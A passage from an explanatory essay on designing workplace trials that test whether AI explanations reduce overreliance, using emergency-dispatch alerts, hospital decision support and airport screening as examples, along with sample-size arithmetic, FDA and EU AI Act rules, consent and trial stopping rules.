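Dispatchers also have other demands on their attention and may dismiss a warning without reading it, in which case an explanation attached to it can't help. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a hospital trial that used alerts, without AI, to prompt clinicians to enrol heart-failure patients. The hospital's system showed 1,191 alerts to 216 clinicians, who enrolled only 23 of the 145 eligible patients. On days when physicians saw one of these alerts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones.

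Other staff may do more because of an alert. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, staff saw the AI's reading of patients' heart tracings only on alternate days. More patients went on to invasive evaluation on those days. That could mean fewer missed heart attacks or more unnecessary procedures.

### What an explanation group would have added

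*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the Copenhagen software gave no reasons for its alerts. A trial of explanations would show every dispatcher the alerts, and would also show a randomly chosen half of them the caller's words that had raised the probability most, such as "he's gone blue". Researchers would not need to add errors deliberately, because the software already makes enough.

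If dispatchers with explanations missed fewer arrests, that would suggest some had ignored correct alerts because they couldn't see a reason for them. If they sent fewer full responses after false alerts, the explanations would have helped them reject wrong advice.

The trial could detect a change in how dispatchers respond to false alerts much sooner than a change in how many arrests they miss. If explanations halved the share of arrests that dispatchers miss despite an alert, from 6.9% to 3.5%, the trial would need about 1,330 confirmed arrests to detect the difference, by the standard formula. Blomberg and colleagues collected 654 in 16 months. The software also raised 4,283 false alerts in that time, and about 65% of those calls received a full response. Detecting a fall to 55% would take about 750 false alerts, or less than three months. Some of those patients may have needed a full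 response for another reason, but randomisation should spread them evenly between the groups.

Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts from the main analysis and reported the 65% figure only for hidden and visible alerts combined. Separate figures would have measured overreliance directly, by showing whether seeing a false alert made dispatchers more likely to send a full response.

A trial at work can't randomly assign busy and quiet hours, and callers may differ between them. But it can randomise whether the AI gives an explanation during each. If explanations reduced unnecessary responses in quiet hours but not in busy ones, time pressure would be a likely reason.

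Few researchers have studied these questions in working dispatch centres. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) review the field in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* and still see a need for prospective tests in real conditions.

### Introducing explanations site by site

A hospital group may find it impractical to give different displays to people who work side by side. It can instead run a stepped-wedge trial, in which all sites start with the AI's advice alone and then add explanations at different times, in random order.

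| Site | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advice only | Explained | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| B | Advice only | Advice only | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| C | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Explained | Explained |
| D | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Explained |

This arrangement lets trainers visit one site at a time, and colleagues at a site always have the same display. Every site eventually gets the explanations. This makes it easier to persuade managers to take part, but it is a problem if the explanations turn out to be harmful.

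Most decisions made with explanations come late in the trial, so other changes over time can look like effects of the explanations. Suppose the explanations do nothing, but overreliance falls by two points a month, from 50% in the first month to 42% in the fifth, because staff get to know the AI. Overreliance would then average 48% without explanations and 44% with them. Comparing sites within the same month removes this false benefit if all sites improve at the same rate. With only four sites, one unusual hospital could still distort the result, and an update to the AI halfway through would add to the problem.

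### How quickly natural errors add up

A service with 200 AI-assisted decisions a day and a 5% error rate produces ten wrong outputs a day, or about 300 in 30 days. If half of those wrong outputs came with explanations and every decision were independent, the margin of error on the difference in overreliance between the two halves would be about 11 percentage points.

But the decisions aren't independent. Suppose 20 staff members share the work, each seeing 15 wrong outputs, and ten of the staff get explanations. With the correlation of 0.2 used for the laboratory experiment, the 300 errors give only as much information as about 79 independent ones, and the margin of error doubles to 22 points.

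Running the trial for longer barely helps, because each group has only ten people and each person's decisions tend to be similar. However many errors they see, each group provides at most as much information as 50 independent decisions (10 ÷ 0.2). Detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40% takes about 384 per group, so the trial would need at least 77 people in each.

Researchers could instead give everyone explanations on a random half of decisions and compare each person's decisions with and without them. About 770 wrong outputs would then be enough, which this service would produce in 77 days. As in the laboratory, though, what people learn from the explanations may carry over to decisions without them, even if explanations are switched on or off only between shifts or weeks.

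Researchers also have to find out which outputs were wrong. Blomberg and colleagues could look up every suspected case in Denmark's national cardiac arrest registry, whatever the dispatcher had decided. At an airport checkpoint, researchers usually learn of a false alarm only if the screener follows it, and of a miss only if the screener overrules the software and searches. In the known errors, screeners would therefore seem to follow nearly every false alarm and catch nearly every miss, whatever they actually do.

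Opening a random sample of bags would solve this problem but lose most of the data. If the service in the example checked a random 10% of its decisions, it would confirm about 30 wrong outputs in 30 days instead of 300.

### What regulators assume about urgent decisions

US law exempts software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration says in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026, that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for the review.

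Under the guidance, a good explanation can't exempt such software from oversight, but the guidance does not ban the software or imply that its explanations are useless. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but it would enforce them if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

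The FDA also states that overreliance on automated advice increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 paper. The experiments with puzzles and pathologists give this some support, but the Copenhagen dispatchers often underused correct alerts. The claim that hurried clinicians lack time to review an explanation is better supported than the claim that they will follow the advice.

The exemption for non-urgent decisions assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons will use their own judgement. The experiment with a biased diagnostic model gives this assumption little support, because explanations recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy even though doctors had no time limit. However, that model analysed X-rays, and the exemption never covers software that analyses medical images.

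*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. These measures must suit the risks and the context of use, which could include a shortage of time, but the article makes no separate provision for urgency and sets no test of whether a person can do these things within seconds.

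Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes it apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product rules. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The earlier date applies to software like Copenhagen's. One example of high-risk AI in the European Commission's *Essential Services* is an assistant that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise life-threatening cases. A dispatch centre could spend three months comparing false alerts with and without explanations, and finish well before the rules apply.

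### Consent, deception and stopping a trial

Blomberg and colleagues obtained written consent from the dispatchers. They could not have asked callers, because someone beside a dying relative can't stop to consider a consent form. A trial of explanations can still be fair to callers if experts don't know which display is better and everyone gets at least the usual care.

Staff may find it hard to refuse a trial that their employer supports. Someone other than their manager should ask for consent, and anyone who declines should be able to keep using the ordinary display without penalty.

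Planted errors work only if staff don't know which advice is false. Researchers can still tell staff beforehand that some of the advice will be false. The warning may make people more alert, but every group receives it, so the comparison between displays remains fair.

Researchers should debrief participants before they return to work. A physician who has just seen an AI give dangerous advice in two of six cases might reject good advice from a hospital system that errs in one case out of 20. Researchers should therefore explain that they planted the errors and state how accurate the real system is. People who accepted a dangerous dose may also feel ashamed or fear for their jobs. Researchers should tell them that the errors were chosen to be convincing, and let them withdraw their data. Managers should never see individual results.

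Airport screeners can be tested during real work with something close to a planted error. Software can add a picture of a knife to the X-ray of a harmless bag, show a false "clear" verdict and reveal the test once the screener has answered. Missing the knife puts nobody in danger because the bag is harmless. But frequent tests would make the software seem less reliable than it is, and screeners might start to overrule its correct verdicts on real bags.

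A trial at work also needs rules, set in advance, for stopping if the explanations do harm. An independent committee should check the results, because researchers may be reluctant to end their own trial. If the committee applied the usual 5% threshold at each of five checks, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none exists. A stricter threshold at each check corrects for this but delays the discovery of real harm.

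Waiting for the right answers adds to the delay. If the service in the example learns them after two weeks, 140 more wrong outputs will have appeared before the committee can judge the first of them. If half of those came with explanations, and the explanations made staff accept 20 more wrong outputs in every hundred, staff would make 14 additional wrong decisions. The committee should therefore also watch for same-day signs, such as dispatchers taking longer to send ambulances, and pause the explanations if the slowdown passes a limit set before the trial.
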